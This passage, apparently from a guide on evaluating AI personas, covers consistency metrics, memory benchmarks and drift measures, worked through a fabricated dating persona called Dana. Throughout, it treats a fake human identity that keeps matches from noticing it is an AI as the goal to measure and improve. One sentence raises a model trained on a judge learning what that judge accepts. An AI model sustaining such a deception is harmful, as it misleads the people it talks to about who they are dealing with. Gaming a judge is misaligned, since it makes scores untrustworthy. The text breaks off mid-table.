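In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues use a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to judge the comparisons, and define three scores. In each, *J*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the judge finds *x* and *y* consistent and 0 otherwise.

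*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the speaker's lines that fit the profile *P*:

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the speaker's line at turn *t*, and *T* is the number of lines. The judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation.

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit everything the speaker has said before:

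$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\ \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because of the minimum, a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line. The sum starts at the second line because the first has nothing to conflict with. For this score, the judge doesn't see the profile.

*Question-and-answer consistency* is the share of correct answers to *K* questions about the profile, put to the speaker after every turn:

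$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

Abdulhai and colleagues have the judge write five multiple-choice questions for each profile. The correct answer to question *k* is *a*ₖ, and *â* is the answer the speaker gives after turn *t*. When the speaker answers, its prompt still contains the profile, so the test doesn't depend on memory, and a wrong answer means that the model departed from the profile.

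Suppose Dana sends a match these five messages:

| Turn | Dana's line | Fits the profile? | Fits her earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm a school nurse in Leeds." | Yes | – |
| 2 | "I've never had a pet." | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | "I had two glasses of wine on Friday." | No | Yes |
| 4 | "I've had my cat since 2019." | Yes | No (turn 2) |
| 5 | "I've never touched alcohol." | Yes | No (turn 3) |

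Four of the five lines fit the profile, so prompt-to-line consistency is 0.8. Two of the four later lines fit the lines before them, so line-to-line consistency is 0.5. For the third score, suppose the evaluator asks only two questions after each turn, for ten answers in total. After turns 3 and 4, Dana gives the wrong answer about whether she drinks. After turn 5, she says she would happily start a conversation with a stranger on a train, although her profile describes her as shy. Seven of the ten answers are right, so the third score is 0.7.

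The cat affects only the line-to-line score, because the profile doesn't mention pets. The remark about strangers affects only the question-and-answer score, because none of her five messages addressed the subject. At turn 5 Dana matches her profile again, but her line-to-line score drops because she contradicts an earlier line. That score shows that two lines disagree but not which is wrong. It is the only one of the three that doesn't need the profile.

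### Baseline scores by task

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the metrics to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. The models played a person making conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. Each cell gives the three models' average scores in that order:

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Question-and-answer |
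|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.62 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Student | 0.82 / 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.89 |
| Patient | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.85 / 0.81 |

When Llama acted as a conversation partner, only 62% of its lines were consistent with the profile, but 99% were consistent with its own earlier lines. One of the published conversations shows how this can happen. The profile describes Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. In his first message, Ethan says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity, and he keeps to that story for the rest of the conversation.

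Ethan's prompt-to-line score of 0.6 is too high. The judge rejected his first two messages but accepted a later one about his five years with the charity, because on its own it suited someone who cares about the environment. Judging lines one at a time catches the first departure from a profile more reliably than it catches later lines that build on that departure.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a related pattern with Llama and Mistral. As conversations grew longer, line-to-line consistency tended to rise while prompt-to-line consistency fell. They suggest that lines inconsistent with the prompt generally agree with each other, so the line-to-line score improves as they accumulate, and they conclude that this measure is less reliable on its own. That is right for a chatbot that has to follow its instructions, but it is less clear for a fabricated identity, since the people talking to Ethan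 have never heard of the brewery and would find nothing wrong.

Whether consistency fell as conversations got longer also depended on the task. In a separate breakdown for Llama, prompt-to-line consistency dropped from 0.74 in 10-line therapy conversations to 0.57 in 60-line ones, but rose from 0.49 to 0.71 in open conversation.

Larger models did much better in two of the three roles. On a sample of 30 conversations, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had prompt-to-line scores between 0.95 and 0.99 as conversation partners and students, but scored 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues observe that simulated patients tend to be "cured" within a few turns, going from depressed to thriving. Like Shin and colleagues, they suspect that training on human preferences is the cause, so a model playing Dana may be more likely to contradict her shyness than her job. All these models are well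 behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the scores don't show the best that AI can do.

They also don't show how well the judge detects contradictions. Its line-to-line verdicts matched human ratings about nine times in ten, but overall agreement is a poor measure of the share of real contradictions a judge finds, which is what matters in a long record with few of them.

The judge's verdicts can also contradict its explanations. It had to explain its reasoning and then answer "YES" if a line contradicted the profile. In one published conversation, it explained that all five of a student's lines suited the student's way of learning, but it answered "YES" for three of them. The student scored 0.4, although the judge's explanations supported a score of 1. One example doesn't show how common this error is. Anyone scoring Dana should keep the judge's explanations and check a sample of them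 against the verdicts.

### Training a model on the metric

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate replies that score highly. They scored replies on prompt-to-line consistency, which rose from 0.62 to 0.98 for the conversation partner (a 58.5% increase), from 0.82 to 0.99 for the student (20.6%) and from 0.66 to 0.90 for the patient (37.6%).

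Training the model to imitate the collected conversations also brought the conversation partner's score to 0.98, so reinforcement learning wasn't responsible for all of the improvement. But imitation left the student's score unchanged at 0.83 and lowered the patient's to 0.56, so reinforcement learning made the difference in these harder roles.

The published training results cover only prompt-to-line consistency, so they don't show whether the trained model contradicted its own earlier lines less often or answered more questions correctly. The same kind of judge also supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what this judge accepts. That is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings support the improvement.

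Nie and colleagues had a chatbot generate 40 possible replies and used their classifier to avoid the ones it flagged as contradictory. Contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1% of replies by the classifier's count, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% by the count of human judges. If a developer has already tuned a persona on a consistency metric, an evaluator should therefore score it with a different judge, and preferably with a different metric as well.

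A high score after training can also mean the persona has become rigid. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may penalise justified changes, such as a patient feeling better because the therapy is working. By the same standard, a Dana who was as guarded in week six as on the first day would receive a perfect score.

### Comparing all of Dana's claims

Dana has 48 checkable claims on record. To compare each of them with every other, the judge has to consider

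$$\frac{48 \times 47}{2} = 1{,}128$$

pairs. In the worked example, it flags 34 of them as contradictions, or 3%.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. If Dana doubled her claims to 96, there would be 4,560 pairs, and a persona with 1,000 claims would have almost half a million. Giving the judge each new claim together with all the earlier ones, as Abdulhai and colleagues do, reduces the number of requests for Dana's original claims from 1,128 to 47. The judge still has to make the same 1,128 comparisons, and as the list gets longer it has more chances to overlook one.

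Another way is to compare only claims on the same subject. If Dana's 48 claims fell evenly into eight subjects, there would be 15 pairs in each and 120 in total, about a tenth of the original number. But this misses contradictions between claims filed under different subjects. For example, "I was in York on Saturday" might go under travel and "I spent Saturday fixing the boiler at home" under housing. With 48 claims, checking every pair is practical and avoids this problem. With thousands, some filtering is unavoidable, and the evaluator should report which pairs were not checked. Even checking every pair will miss contradictions that take three statements to establish.

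The 34 flags also come from fewer than 34 mistakes. Suppose Dana makes six claims that mention her brother, such as his name and his job, and then says once that she is an only child. That one statement contradicts all six claims and produces six flags. An evaluator should therefore group flags by the claim that caused them and report both the number of flags and the number of claims that caused them, because a persona that slips once is very different from one that slips six times.

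Some flags will also be wrong, for the same reason that most of the DECODE classifier's flags were. If the judge flagged just 1% of the compatible pairs, that would produce about 11 false alarms, a third of the 34 flags. The flagged pairs are worth reading, but until someone has checked a sample by hand, 34 is not a reliable count of the times Dana contradicted herself.

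## Testing whether a persona remembers what it has disclosed

A persona can forget most of what it has said without contradicting itself. On 3 March, Dana tells a match that she broke her wrist skiing at nineteen. On 24 March, he suggests an afternoon at an indoor ski slope, "if your wrist is up to it", and she answers, "My wrist? What about it?" A judge looking for contradictions would pass her reply because it doesn't conflict with anything in the claim record. The match, however, will notice that she has forgotten the story.

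A real nurse who forgot that conversation would still remember breaking her wrist, but Dana's only record of the accident is the text of her own messages. Memory for one's own facts (*own-fact memory*) is therefore a different problem from memory for what the other person has said (*partner-fact memory*), where people and models both depend on the conversation. Matches will also judge Dana differently for forgetting her own brother's name, which could reveal that she is fake, than for forgetting the name of a match's dog, which is only a little rude.

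Most memory benchmarks test partner-fact memory, so it matters whose facts a score is about before anyone applies it to Dana.

### Multi-Session Chat and DuLeMon

PersonaChat's conversations each took place in one sitting. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) extended them into Multi-Session Chat, in which the same two characters talk again after a gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days. The longest conversations have five sessions and about 66 messages. The gaps are imaginary, and a different crowdworker might play the character each time. Like Dana, these crowdworkers knew their character's past only from notes, in this case a summary of the earlier sessions.

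To find out which notes mattered, the researchers gave a chatbot different summaries and measured its perplexity on the human messages that opened each new session. Lower perplexity means the summary made the message easier to predict.

| Summary given to the model | Opening of session 2 | Opening of session 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.96 | 10.46 |
| The speaker's own facts | 8.40 | 8.39 |
| The partner's facts | 7.66 | 8.07 |
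| Both | 6.98 | 7.77 |

Both kinds of fact help. Xu, Szlam and Weston write that the speaker's own summary matters slightly more, but their figures show the reverse. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, and a model can predict that text fairly well and still get a brother's name wrong.

They also had people chat with the finished chatbots. Versions that summarised earlier sessions brought up the partner's earlier topics in 26% to 34% of replies, compared with 14.5% for an older chatbot, but brought up their own earlier topics about as often as it did. The researchers think this is an important reason people found these versions more engaging. That preference may also explain why later work concentrated on remembering facts about the partner.

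*Long Time No See! Open-Domain Conversation with Long-Term Persona Memory* (Xu, Gou and colleagues, 2022) introduced DuLeMon, a dataset of 27,501 Chinese dialogues, and a chatbot with separate memories for facts about the user and facts about itself. Each chatbot tested held ten conversations of four sessions each with a simulated user, and crowdworkers scored its replies from 0 to 2 for consistency with the persona information in the conversation so far. The original chatbot scored 0.13, a version trained on DuLeMon scored 0.40, and the version with the two memories scored 0.87.

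A score of 0.13 seems too low for a chatbot that only contradicted itself now and then, especially as the same raters gave it 1.70 for coherence. The raters probably also marked down replies that made no use of earlier facts. If so, the score measures memory more than contradiction. But it combines the two memories in one number, so it doesn't show how well the chatbot remembered its own facts.

### LoCoMo and its dated event graphs

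*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoCoMo, a dataset of conversations between pairs of language models that run for up to 32 sessions. Each model received a persona and an *event graph*, a dated list of events in the character's life with links from causes to effects. If Dana were a LoCoMo character, her graph might link a job offer in May 2015 to her move to Leeds in August. Human annotators then edited the conversations to keep them consistent with the graphs.

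An event graph determines the right answers before the conversation begins, whereas Dana's evaluator has to write the claim record afterwards. LoCoMo's tasks include reconstructing each speaker's graph from the conversation and answering questions about the conversation. *AMA* (2026) is one of many papers that use these questions to test a memory system. It used 1,540 of them: 841 needed one piece of the conversation, 282 needed several, 321 concerned time and 96 needed outside knowledge.

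*LycheeMemory V2* (2026) describes the task as recovering personal facts about two named speakers and keeping track of which speaker a question refers to. The model that answers the questions plays neither speaker, so its work is closer to that of Dana's evaluator than to Dana's own.

According to the LoCoMo project's web page, models trailed people by 56% overall and by 73% on questions about time. These results are old and may come from a different set of conversations than newer results do. The web page gives an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation, while the published paper gives 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. Comparing LoCoMo scores therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

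### LongMemEval

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, wrote 500 questions about conversations between a user and an AI assistant. They hid the answers in long histories of mostly unrelated chats, of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the longer one. The user usually reveals a fact in passing, for example by asking about insurance for a new car. There are seven types of question, and an evaluator can turn most of them round to ask about Dana:

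| Question type | What the system has to do | Version for Dana's own facts |
|---|---|---|
| User fact | Recall something the user said | None, since this is partner-fact memory |
| Assistant fact | Recall something the assistant said | "What did you break when you went skiing?" |
| Preference | Take the user's tastes into account | "Fancy a weekend in a tent?" (she hates camping) |
| Several sessions | Combine facts from different days | "Which towns have you told me about?" |
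| Update | Give the latest value | "Where are you working these days?" |
| Time | Work out dates and order | "Was the skiing before you moved to Leeds?" |
| False premise | Recognise that nobody mentioned it | "What did you say your sister does?" |

GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions, but 61% when it received the whole 115,000-token history. Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial products with built-in memory, using 97 questions and much shorter histories. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58% correctly and Coze with the same model answered 33%, compared with 92% when GPT-4o read these shorter histories in full.

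They had to leave the assistant-fact questions out of that comparison because neither product remembered anything the assistant had said. If Dana had run on either product in August 2024, its long-term memory would have kept what her match said about the dog but not what she said about her own brother.

### Newer benchmarks and current scores

Scores have improved since then. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published LongMemEval scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems, depending on the system, the underlying model and the test version. Not all of the improvement comes from better memory. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, these scores increasingly reflect how well the underlying model reasons. The standard history of 115,000 tokens now fits into many models' context windows, so a high score is weak evidence that a system can remember what was said over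 months of contact.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026), the official successor to LongMemEval, no longer tests memory for personal facts. Its 451 questions cover what a web-browsing agent should have learned from past tasks, with histories of 25 million or 115 million tokens.

Other recent benchmarks also use conversations, but their questions are mostly about the user. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes PersonaMem (2025) as a test of whether a model can follow a user's changing profile. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, in which a correct answer must also avoid outdated facts about the user. *EngramaBench* (2026) has 150 questions about five invented people, to be answered after 20 conversations with each.

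A few benchmarks do test whether an agent remembers its own statements. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) has a category for this, and *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats it as a separate ability when it compares benchmarks. But the statements are the kind an assistant makes. In Convomem's example, the user asks which project-management tool the AI recommended. *DyadMem* (2026) gives its agent a personality and a long memory, but its instructions also state that the agent has no body, no address and no real private life, so it has no life events to disclose and later remember.

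Dana is most like the characters in MemReal-Bench, which *We Are What We Remember* (2026) introduces. The benchmark tests characters in pairs and groups, first with direct questions about facts and then with situations in which their shared past should affect the reply.

| Benchmark | Whose facts it tests |
|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat | Both speakers' |
| DuLeMon | Both speakers', in one combined score |
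| LoCoMo | Two characters', with the model as an outside reader |
| LongMemEval | Mostly the user's |
| PersonaMem and Memora | The user's |
| Convomem | Mostly the user's, with a category for the assistant's own statements |
| MemReal-Bench | Characters' shared experiences |

*DimMem* (2026), which tests another memory system on LongMemEval, lists 56 of the benchmark's 500 questions, or 11%, as assistant-fact questions. None of the scores above separately measures how well an agent remembers personal facts that it made up about itself. Results on facts about the conversation partner are some guide, because the same software often handles both, but the two commercial products show that the results can differ widely. An evaluator who wants to know how well Dana remembers her own story will have to test that directly.

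### Recall as a function of elapsed time

The basic measure is the share of disclosed facts that the persona can still give correctly after a certain delay:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}\mathbf{1}(a_i = c_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of questions asked *d* days after the persona disclosed the fact, *a*ᵢ is its answer, and *c*ᵢ is the claim on record. Plotting *R* against *d* gives a *recall curve*. This method checks each answer against the claim record, whereas repeating a demographic question checks two answers against each other. The evaluator should choose facts at random from the record, since those that come to mind first are likely to be the ones Dana has mentioned most often.

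A missing answer and a wrong answer both lower *R*, but they should be counted separately. Most people would forgive Dana for asking "Remind me, what did I say?", but if she says it was her ankle, she has contradicted her story as well as forgotten it.

Asking about a fact can also spoil later tests of it. If the evaluator asks about the wrist on day one and Dana answers correctly, the answer becomes part of the conversation, and a question on day seven then tests a memory that is only six days old. A developer can avoid this by questioning a saved copy of the persona at each delay and then discarding the copy. An outside investigator, who can't copy the persona, has to ask about different facts each time.

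Days are also only a rough proxy for what makes a model forget, which is how much text has arrived since the disclosure and what the software has done with the older messages. In Multi-Session Chat, removing information about how long ago the last session took place barely changed perplexity. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) measures recall against the number of turns in the conversation and finds that isolated facts hold up well, recall of events spread over time declines steadily, and memory for constraints that the speaker only implied collapses. A recall curve for Dana should therefore show the number of messages as well as the number of days, and identify the kinds of fact it covers.

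### Putting events in order

People tell stories out of sequence, so Dana may remember every event and still muddle the order. A simple score is the share of event pairs she puts in the right order. Suppose she has mentioned the skiing accident, her move to Leeds, a friend's wedding last summer and her trip to York. Four events make six pairs, so if her only mistake is placing the move before the accident, she gets five of six right and scores 0.83.

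The benchmarks use separate questions to test memory of when things happened. One LongMemEval question is whether the user started the tomato or the marigold seeds first. The LongMemEval judge accepts a count that is off by one, such as 19 days when the right answer is 18. A test of Dana should allow at least the same error, because few people could say exactly how many days ago they were in York.

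### Recognising what was never disclosed

A test that asks only about real disclosures rewards a persona for agreeing with everything, so the evaluator also needs to ask about things Dana never mentioned.

An assistant should answer such a question with "I don't know". But if a match asks Dana for her brother's name and she has never given it, a real person in her place would tell him, so the test shouldn't penalise her for supplying a new name. The benchmark's wording therefore has to change so that the question is about the conversation, as in "What did you tell me your brother was called?" The correct reply is that she hasn't told the match yet.

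Published scores often leave out this part of the test. Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 are adversarial, including some with no answer in the conversation. *AMA* and *LycheeMemory V2* leave out all 446. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* also drops them, because most of the systems it compares don't support them. LongMemEval has only 30 false-premise questions, or 6% of the total. In *EngramaBench*, 40 of the 150 questions are adversarial.

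A persona can also invent an earlier disclosure, which is worse than failing to recall one. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants accept false memories of what the user said. It generates both detailed and general false memories and builds them into questions that begin with phrases like "Do you remember when I told you about". The assistant fails if it plays along. A similar test for Dana would use a false memory of something she said. Her match writes, "You told me you used to be a lifeguard, right?" If she says yes and describes the pool, she has accepted a disclosure that she never made. She might also invent one without any prompting, by writing "As I said, I was a lifeguard".

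A contradiction check won't catch the false claim that Dana worked as a lifeguard, because nothing else in the record rules it out. The evaluator should report both Dana's recall and the share of false disclosures she accepts. If she accepted all of them, a "yes" to a true one wouldn't show that she remembered it. The evaluator should also test false disclosures in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded, or at the very end of the test, since otherwise the lifeguard job becomes part of her history.

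With several matches, Dana may also tell the skiing story to one man and then write "As I told you" to another who never heard it. *Staying In Character* (2026) points out that role-playing benchmarks mainly test whether a reply suits the character and give less evidence on whether the character should know the facts in it. To detect this mistake, the evaluator has to record who received each claim as well as which account Dana used.

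### Dana's recall curve

In the worked example, the evaluator picks 20 facts that Dana disclosed in her first week and asks about each one after 1, 7 and 21 days, using a fresh copy every time. The last column gives a 95% interval, the range of true recall rates reasonably compatible with the result. The calculation uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Days since disclosure | Facts recalled | Recall | 95% interval |
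|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 7 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 21 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

Dana answers 50 of 60 questions correctly, an average of 83%. A persona that recalled 17, 17 and 16 facts would have the same average, but it would miss three facts from the start and then lose almost nothing, while Dana starts well and keeps forgetting. The average also depends on when the evaluator asks. Without the questions on day 21, Dana's average would be 90%.

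Twenty questions are too few to say much about any single point. After 21 days, Dana's true recall could be below half or as high as 85%. The intervals for day one and day 21 overlap, but the questions cover the same facts, so it is better to compare them fact by fact. Suppose the six facts she misses on day 21 include the one she missed on day one. Five facts have then gone from right to wrong, and none has gone the other way. If the delay made no difference, each change would be as likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all five going the same way would be

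$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

or about 6%. The decline is probably real, but this test alone doesn't prove it. The shape of the curve is even less certain. Dana loses about 1.7 points a day in the first stretch and 1.1 in the second, which might mean that her forgetting is slowing down, but one more wrong answer on day 21 would cut the difference by more than half, and two more would reverse it.

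Narrowing the interval around a score of 70% to about ten points either way would take around 80 questions, and five points either way would take more than 300, but Dana has only 48 checkable claims. A developer could run the same profile several times and combine the results, but that would measure the system behind Dana rather than this particular Dana. The interval also assumes that the facts are independent. If one bad summary omitted everything she had said about her brother, several answers would fail together, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the table shows.

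### Failures of storage, retrieval and use

Dana can fail to mention her wrist for three reasons, which largely match Wu and colleagues' division of memory into indexing, retrieval and reading.

| Failure | What happened | How it shows in Dana's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The memory never recorded the accident, or lost it later | She can't say what she broke, however the match asks |
| Retrieval | The memory contains the accident, but the software didn't supply it for this reply | "Any old injuries?" fails, but "What did you break when you went skiing?" works |
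| Use | The model received the fact and ignored or misread it | She tells the story when asked, then wonders aloud what skiing is like |

The shape of the recall curve can depend on how storage fails. In the 2024 test of commercial products, Coze often failed to record a fact, which would produce a curve that starts low and stays flat. ChatGPT usually recorded the fact but later altered it while compressing its notes, so its curve would start high and fall, like Dana's.

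Retrieval failures are the easiest to overlook. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes memories that still appear in the list of stored facts but never reach the model, so the system has in effect forgotten them. The error goes unnoticed because nobody sees the answer that the memory would have produced. An evaluator who only checks that the accident is in Dana's stored notes would conclude that she remembers it.

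Systems often fail to use a fact even after retrieving it. With Wu and colleagues' best setup, 40% to 50% of the wrong answers came after the software had found the right passages. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tests an assistant shared by a group, comparing direct questions about a memory with requests that depend on it. In 21% to 27% of cases, memory systems could recall the fact when asked but didn't use it when it was needed, compared with 11% to 16% for models that received the full history. Of the memories that the memory systems left unused, 64% had reached the model's input. The other 36% had not, so those were retrieval failures.

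Direct questions usually mention the thing they ask about, which makes retrieval easier. A recall curve built only from such questions will tend to overestimate how well Dana remembers in ordinary conversation. The invitation to the ski slope is a better test of whether she uses what she has disclosed, because it gives her a reason to bring up the accident without asking about it. But it is harder to score, since a real person might not mention the accident either. A fair comparison requires data on how often real people bring up such things.

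A developer can tell the three failures apart by checking whether the fact is in the stored notes and whether it was in the text supplied for that reply. If it was in neither, storage failed. If it was only in the notes, retrieval failed, and if it was in both, the model failed to use it. The developer can also repeat the question with only the relevant message as context, as Wu and colleagues did. If Dana still gets it wrong, the length of her history isn't the cause. An outside investigator sees only the answers and can do little more than try hints. A correct answer after a hint is weak evidence, because a wrist is a fairly obvious guess for someone who fell while skiing.

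## Measuring gradual drift away from the persona

In week one, the match asks Dana whether she would come to a birthday party with thirty guests, and she writes, "God, no. I'd end up hiding in the kitchen." In week six he mentions another party and she writes, "Sounds amazing, count me in!" People change their minds about parties, so these messages don't contradict each other. But if twenty answers like these all shift in the same direction, Dana hardly resembles the shy nurse in her profile. To detect this drift, an evaluator has to ask her the same questions at several points and look for a trend.

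### Asking the same questions in a copy

A *probe* is a fixed question put to the persona at several points so that the answers can be compared. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the probes to Dana before her first message and save the answers.
2. At chosen turns, say after 100, 500 and 2,000 messages, copy the conversation so far.
3. Ask the probes in the copy, then delete it.
4. Compare the answers with the ones saved at the start.

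As in a recall test, asking questions in a copy keeps them from influencing later answers in the real conversation. Regular questioning there might keep Dana shy when she would otherwise have drifted. Each probe also needs its own copy, since an answer about parties could influence the next one about holidays.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so Dana may answer the same question differently even with no conversation in between. The evaluator should ask each probe question several times at the start. A later change is evidence of drift only if it is larger than the differences among those first answers.

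The question-and-answer consistency measure of Abdulhai and colleagues closely resembles this procedure, but its questions come from the profile. Drift is more likely to show in answers to questions that the profile doesn't directly answer, such as how Dana would spend a free Saturday.

### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots talk to each other, which can produce long conversations without human effort. Each chatbot received a system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before a conversation, and the researchers measured how well it followed them. They found significant drift within eight rounds in models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5. They call this *instruction drift*, but an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in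 Language Model Dialogs*, called it *persona drift*.

They attribute part of the drift to *attention*, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier text when it computes the next word. Over a long exchange, the instructions at the start receive less and less weight. Dana's profile is also a few sentences at the start of a very long text, so she could lose her shyness even with the whole profile still in the context window.

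These models are several generations old, so the eight-round figure is weak evidence about current systems. *Persistent Personas?* points out that when two models talk to each other, a change in one may come from the length of the conversation or from the other model's influence, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### The distance between two answers

To compare a late answer with an early one, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for simulating conversations between two language models, calculate how far apart their meanings are. They first turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a separate model so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Drift at turn *t* is then

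$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}),\,E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where *A*⁽⁰⁾ is the answer before the conversation, *A*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* produces the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score runs from 0 for no change to a theoretical maximum of 2.

Suppose the evaluator asks Dana what motivates her. At the start she says, "Keeping my head down and doing right by the kids at school." After 500 messages she says, "Meeting new people and saying yes to everything!" If the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers is 0.7, her drift is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is a lot, the evaluator needs the distance between two answers that Dana gives before any conversation, and preferably also the distance between her answers and those of a different persona.

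Luo and Laban asked each persona three probe questions, about its values, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it. They asked these in a separate call to the model so that the questions would not affect the conversation. They ran 150 conversations of up to 20 messages for each of three models. When the conversation history was supplied in the standard way, GPT-4o-mini's answers to all three questions drifted gradually over the conversation.

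They mainly compared two formats for that history. The choice of format changed average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the probe. These differences are small on a scale that reaches 2, but most were statistically significant. An evaluator who changes the software around a persona between two checks could therefore mistake the software's effect for drift.

The method assumes that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding. Luo and Laban call this a standard assumption, but it is only approximately true. The method can also miss a real change in meaning. "I love parties" and "I hate parties" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though Dana has reversed her opinion.

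The wording of a probe can also make the answer depend on the conversation's topic. Luo and Laban intend their probes to be independent of the topic, but one probe asks what guides the persona's decisions "in this situation". If Dana has spent the day talking about her brother's divorce, a sensible answer will differ from the one she gave before the conversation.

### Falling back to the default

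Embedding distance shows that Dana has changed but not what she has changed into. *Persistent Personas?* shows what models change into when they play eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the vampire Lestat. Seven models played each character and also went through the same conversations with no character assigned.

The user's side of every conversation was a fixed list of 102 messages, so no second chatbot could influence the result. In one type of conversation, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, work and favourite books. In the other, which the researchers call goal-oriented, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked their test questions after each cut.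 This let them use one long conversation for hundreds of questions.

A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, style, and whether the reply stayed in character. All three scores fell as the conversations grew longer, and fell further in the goal-oriented ones. The researchers also gave the characters a personality interview covering the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The characters' scores moved away from their reference values and towards the scores of the same model with no assigned character.

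The wording changed in the same way. Software looked for word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the model's ordinary ones, such as "Magnificent" for the conceited hunter Gaston and "As an AI" for the ordinary model. It found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full conversation than at the start (95% interval: 37% to 46%). The models were returning to their default manner rather than becoming erratic.

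Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, was asked what kind of drug crack is after each of two 102-round conversations. After an interview, it refused to answer and described itself as "a safe and helpful AI assistant", an obvious break from the persona. After a series of practical requests, it explained the drug and its dangers. That reply is harder to notice as drift because it contradicts nothing about Lestat, though any chatbot could have written it.

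An evaluator who measured only how helpful Dana was would report this kind of drift as an improvement. Characters at first followed general instructions less well than the model with no character, and this gap gradually closed in the interview conversations.

Applying these results to Dana requires care. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's ratings of conversation replies, the two agreed exactly on 64% and to within a point on 94%, though agreement to within a point is only a moderately strict standard on a five-point scale. The models' training data also included a great deal about Michael Scott, whereas they have only five sentences about Dana, so her persona may well fade faster. A 102-round conversation is longer than almost any that people have with chatbots, but it comes to about 200 messages, which is one day of Dana's correspondence with her match. Larger models lost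 less of their character, but even the largest tested lost a significant amount.

### Sessions with thousands of turns

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) use much longer conversations and study a different persona, the helpful assistant that AI companies train their models to be. Here the model drifts in the opposite direction to Lestat, starting to talk like someone with tastes and a past. They took three real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ranging from 3,746 to 9,716 turns, although the paper elsewhere gives the longest as 9,643. They then probed 23 models in copies of these sessions.

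A language model scores each answer from 0 to 3. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model scores 3 if it explains that it has no personal preferences and 0 if it simply says "Python" and gives its reasons. The researchers compare these scores with the ones the same model gets after meaningless filler text of the same length:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left(\bar{J}_p^{\text{filler}} - \bar{J}_p^{\text{session}}\right)$$

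*P* is the set of probes, and *J̄* is the average score over several rewordings of a probe. A positive Δ means the model sounds less like an assistant after the real session than after the filler. Comparing with filler instead of turn zero removes the effect of length.

Late in the longest session, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 1.00 across the 23 models and was at least 0.30 for 17 of them. The highest value, for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session. Neither the company behind a model nor its use of step-by-step reasoning predicted how far it would drift.

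The size of the gap depended heavily on the choice of probes. Ding and colleagues have 25 probes in five groups. For six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 on questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", but only 0.09 on questions like "What is your name?". The main results use only the five probes about programming, and the full set gives smaller gaps in the same direction. If this pattern holds for other personas, an evaluator who asks Dana only for her name and job will conclude that she hasn't changed.

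For four Claude models, the researchers also measured when the gap appeared:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 25 | Turn 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
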